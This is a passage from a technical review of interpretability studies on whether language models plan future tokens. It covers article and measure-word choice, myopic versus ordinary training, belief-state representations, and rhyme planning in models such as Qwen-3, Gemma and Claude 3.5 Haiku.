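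The larger models responded differently to a wrong verb. When the researchers supplied "is" although several animals remained, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tended to write "1", which made the sentence grammatical but the count wrong. GPT-3 had similarly continued "an" with "Indian tiger", but that phrase fit the grammar without saying anything false.

This makes verbs awkward to test by steering. If steering changes "are" to "is" and the answer then becomes "1", the model may just be matching the new verb. Maar and colleagues ruled this out in Google's Gemma3 27B. They asked it how many keys were left after four of seven had gone missing, and steered the hidden state at the question mark towards the answer 1. The model then wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead, it never wrote "1", so steering must have affected the number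 by some route other than the verb.

That was their most striking example from a set of 80 questions. Across all the test questions, steering produced the target number in 9% of cases in one direction and in none in the other. As with their "eye" and "heart" questions, the steering vector could contain separate information about the verb and the number. The experiment shows that the model represents something about the number before it writes the verb, but it is weaker evidence that this representation determines the verb.

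### Similar vectors and stored phrases

Another objection is that the accountant feature raises the probability of "an" without any planning. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for that token. If the output of the accountant feature happened to resemble the vector for "an", the feature would promote "an" directly. This would be enough to produce the right answer if some general mechanism also promoted both "a" and "an" wherever an article is needed.

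Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned word's features while holding every other feature at its original value. The accountant feature could then affect the output directly, but it couldn't activate *say "an"*. The effects became much weaker. Setting the features to zero did less harm, and multiplying them by five made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. So most of the influence passes through other features. Because the test freezes all of these at once, it doesn't show which of them matter, but the circuits suggest that the ones promoting "an" do.

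They also used the features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This, too, counts against a direct link between the noun and its article. It also shows that the plan is limited, since the accountant feature helps a model choose between "a" and "an" when the sentence already needs an article but doesn't usually lead the model to build a phrase that needs one.

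One could also object that "an accountant" is a single item that happens to take up two tokens. A model that has settled on the item and is writing its first part would not be planning in any interesting sense, just as it isn't when it writes the first half of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models behave the same way with "there is 1 dog left", which is much harder to think of as a stored unit.

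Kim and Lee's invented nouns are stronger evidence, because no model can have stored a phrase containing a noun that didn't exist. Their analysis of real words also suggests a general rule. They removed from the models' word vectors the one direction that separates nouns taking "an" from nouns taking "a". Neither a linear classifier nor a small neural network could then tell the two groups apart better than chance. The models seem to mark all nouns along one shared direction, which they wouldn't need if they stored an article for each noun separately. Neither test shows how a model anticipates a noun, because the noun is already given.

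### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and the article has to match. The Qwen-3 models were good at the masculine "el", though none got it right every time. Recall for the feminine "la" improved with model size but never rose above 0.6. Removing or boosting the planned word's features had little effect.

Hanna and Ameisen say the main reason is that there were few such features to change. Those they did find responded to the English word for the planned noun, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect Qwen-3 isn't very capable in languages other than English and Chinese. If so, the result reflects the models' weak Spanish more than their ability to plan.

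Kim and Lee's results in French and Italian fit that explanation. They used 7-billion-parameter models built for those languages, where some articles depend on how the next word begins, as in "l'école" (the school) and "uno studente" (a student). Just before the article, a probe's top five guesses included the coming noun about 95% of the time in French and 91% in Italian, compared with 57% and 37% at randomly chosen positions. Steering along the direction for the noun's initial sound changed the article in 75% of French cases and 66% of Italian ones.

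However, the comparison with Spanish is loose. The French and Italian figures come from the same method as Kim and Lee's English figures, so they have the same limits. French "l'" and Italian "uno" also depend on sound, while the choice between "el" and "la" usually depends on gender, which may be harder for a model to retrieve in advance.

Qwen-3 models are strong in Chinese, so Chinese measure words are a fairer test of whether the mechanism extends beyond English. Hanna and Ameisen chose the ten prompts because larger models gave the expected measure words, so the prompts can be used to test what the measure word depends on, but not to estimate how accurate the models are. The circuits contained features for the planned nouns, such as birds and paintings. Features for particular measure words were often missing, although features that promote measure words in general were common.

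The researchers took two prompts at a time. In one, they suppressed the features for its planned noun and activated those for the other prompt's planned noun. If the planned noun determines the measure word, the model should switch to the measure word that goes with the other noun. The smallest model did so in 20% of cases and the largest in 52.2%. Ten prompts form 90 ordered pairs, so 52.2% corresponds to 47 successful swaps. Because the pairs reuse the same ten prompts, they are less informative than 90 separate tests. But a success requires one particular measure word out of many, which a general disturbance of the model would rarely produce.

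When the researchers held all other features fixed, the effects were about half as large. So a planned noun has more direct influence on a Chinese measure word than on an English article. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. A feature for cattle might well directly promote "head [of cattle]", but a feature for accountants wouldn't directly promote "an". The other half of the effect must pass through later parts of the model, even where the researchers found no transcoder feature for the measure word.

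### Why planning appears late and unevenly

The Qwen-3 models don't acquire a general ability to plan at a particular size. They could reliably choose "is" at 8 billion parameters and "an" at 14 billion, but still couldn't reliably choose "la". When completing rhyming couplets, the same models chose a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare the rest of the line for it.

Hanna and Ameisen explain this by how much a model must learn in order to plan. It has to represent the later word early and learn what that word implies for the words before it. The second part differs from task to task. Knowing that "accountant" requires "an" doesn't help a model choose a verb or build up to a rhyme. A small model has room for only some of these mechanisms, so training should favour those that reduce the loss most, which are the ones for common patterns. They also suggest that models learn to plan only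 after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their loss, such as always choosing "a", which is right most of the time and requires no knowledge of the noun.

The explanation fits the order in which the abilities appear, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test it. Testing it would require following a model during training, or changing how often a pattern occurs in its training text. They studied one family of models at five sizes, and another family might learn the tasks in a different order.

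They also suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, since the text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own text might strengthen that pressure. But under teacher forcing the model still incurs a loss on "an", so it still has an incentive to anticipate the noun. Teacher forcing removes only the additional penalty for having to continue from its own wrong article.

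## Training models without credit for helping later tokens

A model that anticipates "accountant" to choose "an" lowers its loss on "an" itself. Next-token training also rewards computation that helps only with predicting later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed that reward, leaving the rest of the training unchanged, to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on it.

### How a later loss changes earlier computation

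Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the sources of credit, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy. If θ_i is the copy at position i, and ℓ_j is the loss on the token that follows position j, then the gradient of the total loss over n positions is a double sum:

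∇ℓ = Σ_{i=1}^{n} Σ_{j=i}^{n} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

Each term measures how the computation at position i affects the prediction at position j. The inner sum starts at j = i because later computation can't affect an earlier prediction. If the terms are arranged in a grid, the diagonal terms (j = i) reward computation that helps the current prediction, and the off-diagonal terms (j > i) reward computation that helps later predictions.

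In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model predicts "Austin" at "is" (position 5), where attention reads the hidden state from "Texas" (position 4). The off-diagonal term with i = 4 and j = 5 therefore rewards the model for retrieving "Austin" at "Texas", one token before predicting it.

A 64-token text has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models.

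### Removing the credit

Myopic training leaves out the off-diagonal terms. A model trained this way still uses the hidden state at "Texas" when it predicts "Austin", but the training procedure treats that hidden state as fixed. The loss on "Austin" can therefore change how the model uses earlier hidden states, but the model gets no credit for having put useful information in them.

This removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs, which the model needed for the present prediction anyway.

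The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that an ordinary model can reach. Here, a set of weights θ̃ is myopic if it satisfies

θ̃ minimises Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all θ

This means that no other weights would predict the next token better at the current position, given the hidden states that θ̃ produced at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds such weights if the loss has a simple bowl shape and meets some other conditions. A real transformer's loss doesn't have that shape, so they estimate the gap by training one model myopically and another in the ordinary way.

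A small gap could mean that ordinary models do little pre-caching, or that they do a lot but gain barely more accuracy on later tokens than they give up on present ones. The *local myopia bonus* helps to separate these cases. To estimate it, the researchers freeze an ordinary model and train a second model that takes its hidden states for earlier tokens from the frozen one. The second model can use everything the first has stored, but doesn't have to store anything itself. If it predicts much better than the first, the first must have been giving up accuracy on present tokens to prepare for later ones.

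### Tasks that require early work

Wu and colleagues first designed a task in which storing a value early is the efficient solution. At position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is just x_n. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

The model has only two layers. Its first layer can calculate sin(10x_n) at position n, where it is useless, so that the next ten positions can read it and add it to their sums. Otherwise, when the switch comes on, the model has to fetch ten raw numbers and calculate all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

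The losses below measure the output error, divided by p because the sines matter only when the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones barely did better than always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to store each sine even when p was 0.01, which leaves about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that none of the next ten positions will need it.

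Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary models did it. After the first layer, the hidden state at position n contained sin(10x_n) but none of the earlier sines, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could hardly have calculated the sine themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

Wu and colleagues tested a less artificial task by training models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right, while the myopic model got 26%.

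They then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. A padding zero is easy to predict, so the model could use the spare computation at that position to start on the answer. When the numbers were padded to ten places instead of five, the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. Its training didn't reward using the extra positions to prepare the answer, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

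### The gap on ordinary text

These tasks show that transformers can learn to pre-cache. To find out how much training on ordinary text leads to pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages from a web text collection. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, a myopia gap of 0.12. The model that used earlier hidden states from the frozen, ordinarily trained model reached 3.26, so the local myopia bonus was 0.02. A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33.

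Reading earlier positions therefore improves the ordinary model by 2.05 and the myopic one by 1.93. The myopic model gets 94% of the ordinary model's benefit, even though its training gave no credit for helping later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models carry forward.

That comparison makes the gap look smaller than it might otherwise, because a model that sees only the latest token is a very weak baseline. A difference of 0.12 means the ordinary model gives the actual next token about 13% more probability on geometric average, which is a noticeable improvement. The bonus of 0.02 is also consistent with a fair amount of pre-caching. It indicates that pre-caching reduces the model's accuracy on the present token only slightly, perhaps because many tokens are easy enough to predict that the model has spare capacity.

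Myopic training does seem to make predictions somewhat worse later in a passage. On a long sample from a collection of books, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one near the start of each passage, where there is little stored information to use, but fell behind as the passage went on.

Wu and colleagues next trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

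These runs started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training, because 10 million passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch. The models had therefore already learned whatever pre-caching they were going to use. Some of it might survive myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Or a large model might depend on pre-caching and not have time to learn a substitute, which would make the gap too big. The largest model also processed its passages in smaller batches, so it went through eight times as many updates as the smallest and had more opportunity to move away from its starting point.

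All the text experiments, with both GPT-2 and Pythia, used training passages of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, so a model got no credit for storing something that would help 200 tokens later. Since the myopic GPT-2 fell further behind as the passage grew longer, training on longer texts might well produce a larger gap.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had earlier seen the same trend with size. They trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using the same data and tuning the training settings separately for each type. Myopic training reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more at larger ones. They published no numbers and warned readers not to treat these informal experiments as strong evidence. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that the trend appeared in another set of models.

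### Why a small gap is compatible with planning articles

Myopic training still rewards a model for anticipating a noun when doing so helps it choose the article before the noun. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model predicts "an" at the position of "is". If representing an accountant there makes "an" more likely, the benefit comes through a diagonal term, the effect of a position's computation on its own prediction, which myopic training keeps. A model that looked ahead only to improve its present predictions would perform just as well under myopic training, so its myopia gap would be zero.

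An ordinary model might start to identify the profession at "financial" or "records" because this will help at "is". Myopic training gives no credit for this early work, so a myopic model may have to do more of it at "is", in a limited number of layers. It could therefore be worse at choosing articles, even though training rewards it just as strongly for choosing them well.

A small gap isn't evidence that models anticipate nouns, either, since a model that never looked ahead would also have no gap. The figures are averages over all tokens, of which articles are a small share. A better test would compare ordinary and myopic models on the "an" prompts that Hanna and Ameisen wrote, but it would need larger models, because Miller and Neo couldn't get the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to favour "an".

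### A larger gap in a smaller model

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated the comparison in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, using short children's stories that GPT-4 had written. They trained four-layer models on 64-token passages, the same length Wu and colleagues used. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, so model size alone doesn't determine how much pre-caching matters.

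Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of their gap may reflect slower learning. A four-layer model also has less room to work everything out at the last moment. Finally, Wu and colleagues' method lets a later loss adjust the weights that convert an earlier hidden state into a form that attention can read. The method Rofin and colleagues describe doesn't, because it blocks gradients at a slightly later point in attention, and this may leave a myopic model worse at using even its breadcrumbs.

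Probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical roles from the myopic models' hidden states almost as accurately as from those of ordinary models. Rofin and colleagues conclude that models can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. This fits the argument about articles, because grammar mostly helps with the next token. But the probes tested for the grammar of words the model had already read, which is easier than anticipating a noun.

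Pre-caching did seem to help models represent one broader property, how far into the story a passage came. In the middle layers of ordinary models, credit from later tokens contributed more to this representation than credit from the next token.

A simpler task shows why some computations need that credit. Each text began with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The rest of the text repeated whichever token had most often followed "A" in the random part, or was chosen from the tied tokens if there was a tie. A two-layer model can solve this by marking every position just after an "A", then counting the tokens at the marked positions. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward a model for making them in that part of the text. Ordinary models got 99% of the answers right and myopic models 76%. When the task was only to find the most common token,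 which takes a single step of attention, both got 100%.

Rofin and colleagues also looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They took about 14,500 features from one of its middle layers, set each to zero where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For each feature, they divided the total change in predictions of later tokens by the change in the prediction of the next token. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. Most of the features with the highest ratios responded to computer code, such as class and method definitions.

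A feature for "An" had one of the lowest ratios, 0.011, so its effect on the next token was about 90 times its total effect on later ones. This may not support the article argument, because the feature may play no part in choosing the article. Its automatically generated description is "the article 'An' used in various contexts", so it may respond to an "An" already in the text and help to predict the word after it.

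Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple predictor to guess tokens several places ahead from a hidden state. The features this predictor relied on most tended to have lower ratios. They call this strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs, not implicit planning.

The evidence for breadcrumbs is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the kind of planning needed to choose between "a" and "an". A feature for accountants that is active at "is" immediately changes the probability of "an", so it could have a low ratio even though it represents a word the model hasn't written yet.

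### Beliefs about the more distant future

Another line of research suggests that accurate next-token prediction requires a model to keep information about much more than the next token. Suppose a source repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next. After either "10" or "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that digit is 0, the first sequence becomes "100", which must continue with 1, and the second becomes "010", which must continue with 0.

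The source's current step is its hidden state, which is distinct from the model's hidden state. A belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal reader gives to the possible steps. After "01", the reader is certain that the next digit is the random one. After "10", the reader gives equal odds to the fixed 0 and the fixed 1. The two belief states lead to the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digits after it.

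In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. One of their data sources generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

The researchers trained a transformer on the output and used linear regression to find the belief states in its activity. They then measured the distance between the model's representations of each pair of belief states. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The model had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction. It spread these distinctions over several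 layers and largely dropped them in the last one, where only the next token matters.

The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and produced only two or three different tokens. English would require far more belief states than a model could represent separately, so a language model could at best keep a compressed version of them. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the models updated their beliefs the way an ideal reader would.

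Readers in an online discussion disagreed about how this result fits with the small myopia gap in GPT-2. One took the gap as evidence that transformers don't learn to reduce their error over a whole document, except where belief-state theory says they must. Another replied that Wu and colleagues' sine task shows that they do learn this when the data requires it. This leaves open how often natural language requires it. He also considered the gap of 0.12 fairly substantial. A third expected the effect to grow considerably with scale, and guessed that without credit for helping later tokens, the computing power used to train GPT-4 might produce only a GPT-3-level model. That guess extrapolates far beyond the largest model Wu and colleagues tested.

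The two results are compatible because a model can acquire information about the distant future without credit from later tokens. Shai and colleagues measured what information a model has, while the myopia gap measures how much the model's accuracy depends on that credit.

One way is what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a computation it learns for one position also runs at others. In the three-step example, the model needs to work out the current step after "100" to predict the 1. The same weights may work out the possible steps after "10", where this doesn't improve the next prediction. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, because it changes which losses a position gets credit for reducing but keeps the shared weights.

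A transformer also doesn't have to carry its beliefs forward from one position to the next. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that an optimal recurrent network, which can pass information forward only through a single state, must keep everything it will need later. They acknowledge that the implication for transformers is less clear, since a transformer can recompute its beliefs from the earlier tokens.

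*Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, reports signs that transformers do something like this. An ideal reader updates a single belief token by token, while attention adds up separate contributions from earlier positions. In simple settings, the models' intermediate representations differed from an ideal reader's beliefs but were closely related to them, and the researchers could explain the relationship by attention's restriction to adding separate contributions.

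The experiment that comes closest to joining the two lines of research uses the board game Othello. Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of random legal moves. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, though they may matter later. The model represented these squares, but less accurately than squares that affected the next move.

To find out why, the researchers used probes to find the direction that represented each of 16 central squares. They then repeated the training run with the same data in the same order and calculated how much each part of the gradient had pushed the model towards those directions. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the contribution from next-token credit was indistinguishable from zero. Credit from later tokens and circuit sharing both contributed positively, and circuit sharing appeared to contribute more. A myopic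 version of the model was much worse at representing the board and also worse at predicting moves. So in this game, some of the information about the more distant future comes from pre-caching, though the analysis covers only one training run.

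## Rhyming couplets

The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, but a rhyme can affect word choices much earlier in a line. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the six or seven words before it have to make sense with that word. A model that ignores the rhyme until the end may have written a line that no rhyming word can sensibly finish.

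Next-token training rewards looking this far ahead much less, though. Suppose half of first lines call for a rhyme such as "rabbit" at the end of the second line. At some point in the second line, writers use "like" as the next word 30% of the time after those first lines and 10% of the time after the others. A model that ignores the rhyme gives "like" a probability of 20% in every case. Taking the rhyme into account would lower its average loss by only about 0.03 nats (counting only whether the next word is "like"), compared with 0.30 nats per article in the earlier made-up example.

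Using the rhyme lowers the model's loss far more at the end of the line than earlier in it. If the rhyme raises the probability of the actual last word from 1% to 20%, the loss on that token falls by 3 nats. Training therefore gives a model a strong incentive to use the rhyme at the last word and a weak one to use it sooner. The model also never reaches the end of a line in the training text and finds that no rhyming word fits, because the poet has already led the line to one that does.

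### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence that a model plans its rhymes comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced the computation back from "rabbit" using a diagram called a feature circuit, and found that an important part of it happened at the line break, before the second line began. Features at "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the meaning at the last moment.

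When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "habit" much more often, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helped produce "like" three words before "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In this couplet, the same representation caused the last word and shaped the words leading up to it, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

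Lindsey and colleagues tested this more widely by activating the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

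Other lines adapted less well. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the "green" version was "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but doesn't lead up to "green". The 70% figure measures only whether the word appeared at the end, so the evidence that the model builds a line around its planned word comes mainly from the carrot couplet and a few printed examples.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. The researchers present their case studies as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. Haiku had also been fine-tuned, and outside researchers can't examine its hidden states, so the result can't show what next-token training teaches by itself.

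### Changing the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the 23 open models they also tested on articles. Claude wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyming sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing". As with articles, the researchers steered the models with averaged differences in hidden states, which they computed from 85 of the lines for each sound. They added 1.5 times the difference at a single token while the model completed couplets from the other 20 lines.

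Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the second line took the new rhyme about as often as it normally took the original one. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

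Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is present from 1 billion parameters upwards. But a plan is hard to identify at the last word of the first line, because a model that has just read "wing" probably represents how "wing" sounds even if it isn't planning. Steering that representation towards "-ight" may have the same effect as replacing "wing" with "night" in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model didn't start working it out until the last word of the second line.

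Their stronger evidence is a test of the finished lines. They removed the first line and the final word of a couplet, then asked the same model to supply the missing word. In their example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had prepared the line for its rhyme, the line alone should still tend to produce an "-ick" word. In all 23 models, the original rhyme returned more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. The lines therefore contained some preparation, but the test doesn't show how early in the line it began, because the last few words can be enough to produce the rhyme, as when "the day and the" leads to "night".

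In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) objects to the comparison between models. The steering vectors he computed ranged in length from 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in a small Gemma model, so multiplying each by 1.5 may steer one model weakly and another strongly. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of how strongly different models plan, but it matters less for the claim that steering changes the rhyme in each of them.

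### Looking back near the end of the line

A model could produce most of these results without planning the line. The rhyme could have little effect on the second line until the model detects that the line is about to end and retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism like this in the larger Qwen-3 models.

The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, and had the smaller models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if a matching vowel was enough, as in "craze" and "page". The researchers then made feature circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. One of these couplets began with "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which the 14-billion-parameter model completed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

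The circuit works as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sound of "stayed".
2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active.
4. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features act as a marker.
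5. Attention copies the sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes "laid".

Hanna and Ameisen tested the steps separately. Near the start of the second line, they strengthened the features for an approaching line end, and most models then rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had always rhymed, suppressing the same features cut the rhyming rate below 20% in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the end-of-line marker in the first line had a similar effect. The text remained fluent in both cases, so the interventions hadn't simply broken the models.

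They also redirected the five attention heads that seemed most responsible for looking back. This reduced rhyming less, but rhyming still fell well below its original level. Other heads probably carry some of the information.

Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B, although they describe it as planning. Two of its attention heads read from the end of the first line at every token of the second, but they usually affect the next word only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, setting only these two heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the choice between the old and new wording. The main difference from Qwen-3 is that these heads read from the first line throughout the second, not just near its end.

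The look-back mechanism does use information from the first line that becomes useful much later. The sound of "stayed" hardly helps to predict the comma after it, so computing the sound at that point looks like pre-caching. But a model may compute the sound of every word it reads for other reasons, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Does the line suit the new rhyme?

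Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models also plan backward from the rhyme by changing the sound features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and activated those from a different couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rhyming rate. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning.

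The words before the rhyme changed as well. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the altered line diverged from the original sooner than a line that differed only through random sampling. To test whether the changed words were better preparation for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards that rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the altered line was no better suited to it.

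Hanna and Ameisen also had the models complete the lines without steering. The original line nearly always led back to the original rhyme, while the altered one did so only about 60% of the time. The researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly, which guarantees a high score for the original lines, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the original lines were better prepared for their rhymes. Results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards backward planning, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude only that strong backward planning is absent.

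This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found prepared lines in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models. The results probably differ because the tests did. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line had to produce the rhyme alone. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering it, so the model could retrieve the new sound from there regardless of the second line, and a small amount of preparation could easily go unnoticed. The interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen's program for finding sound features missed some of them, while Maar and colleagues used an averaged difference in hidden states, which doesn't depend on finding individual features.

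Both results would make sense if Qwen-3 models prepare the last few words of a line but not the whole line.

### Preparing a short phrase

Some of the Qwen-3 circuits contain direct evidence of preparation on this smaller scale. For most of the couplets Hanna and Ameisen examined, the model relied on features for a sound, but for a small minority, features for a particular word were also active before the model wrote it. One couplet ended with "in the night", and a *say "night"* feature was active before the phrase was complete. Such features often appeared when the rhyme needed a word or two of setup.

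The researchers also tested these features outside poetry, where the models had no rhyme to prepare. They took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories and strengthened the features for a word by a factor of 3, 5 or 7 as the model continued each story. In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers strengthened *say "night"*, she instead "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the features for "dream" often produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

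An output counted as a success if it contained the word, made sense, and included earlier wording adapted to that word. Claude judged whether the text made sense, and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample. The researchers judged the adaptation. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only 10% of its outputs. Strengthening the features too much made the models insert the word where it didn't fit or repeat it with no other text around it.

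This is backward planning over two or three tokens. It is slightly more than choosing "an" before "accountant", since the model has to build a phrase as well as choose between two forms of a word, but much less than the planning Lindsey and colleagues describe in Haiku.

### Is there a plan at the line break?

The line break is a better place to look for a plan than the last word of the first line, because the line break has no sound of its own. If the hidden state at the line break determines the rhyme, the model must have moved information there before starting the second line.

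Ma and Rui tested both positions, the line break and the first word after it, in 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyming word. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break. For Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between the two positions rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

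They then used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the hidden states at one token of the first prompt with those from the second, and counted how often the model switched to the second prompt's rhyme. Each figure in this table comes from 100 completions with the states replaced at every layer:

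| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Except in Gemma-3 27B, the information that the probes found at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. The other models used the last word instead.

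Replacing one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3 27B differed from the other models. In its early layers, only the last word mattered. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's influence dropped sharply and the line break became the main influence, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time. They used five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs at the peak ranged from 40% to 90%, so the exact figures are uncertain. Steering with averaged differences gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

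Even Gemma-3 27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented its later tokens from reading the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well with only one blocked, but blocking both badly damaged its rhyming. Its lines led up to their rhymes best when it could read both.

It is also unclear how much the model has planned by the line break. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model prepared the whole line. The five heads might just copy a sound from one token to the next. In Haiku, by contrast, representations of particular words were active at the line break.

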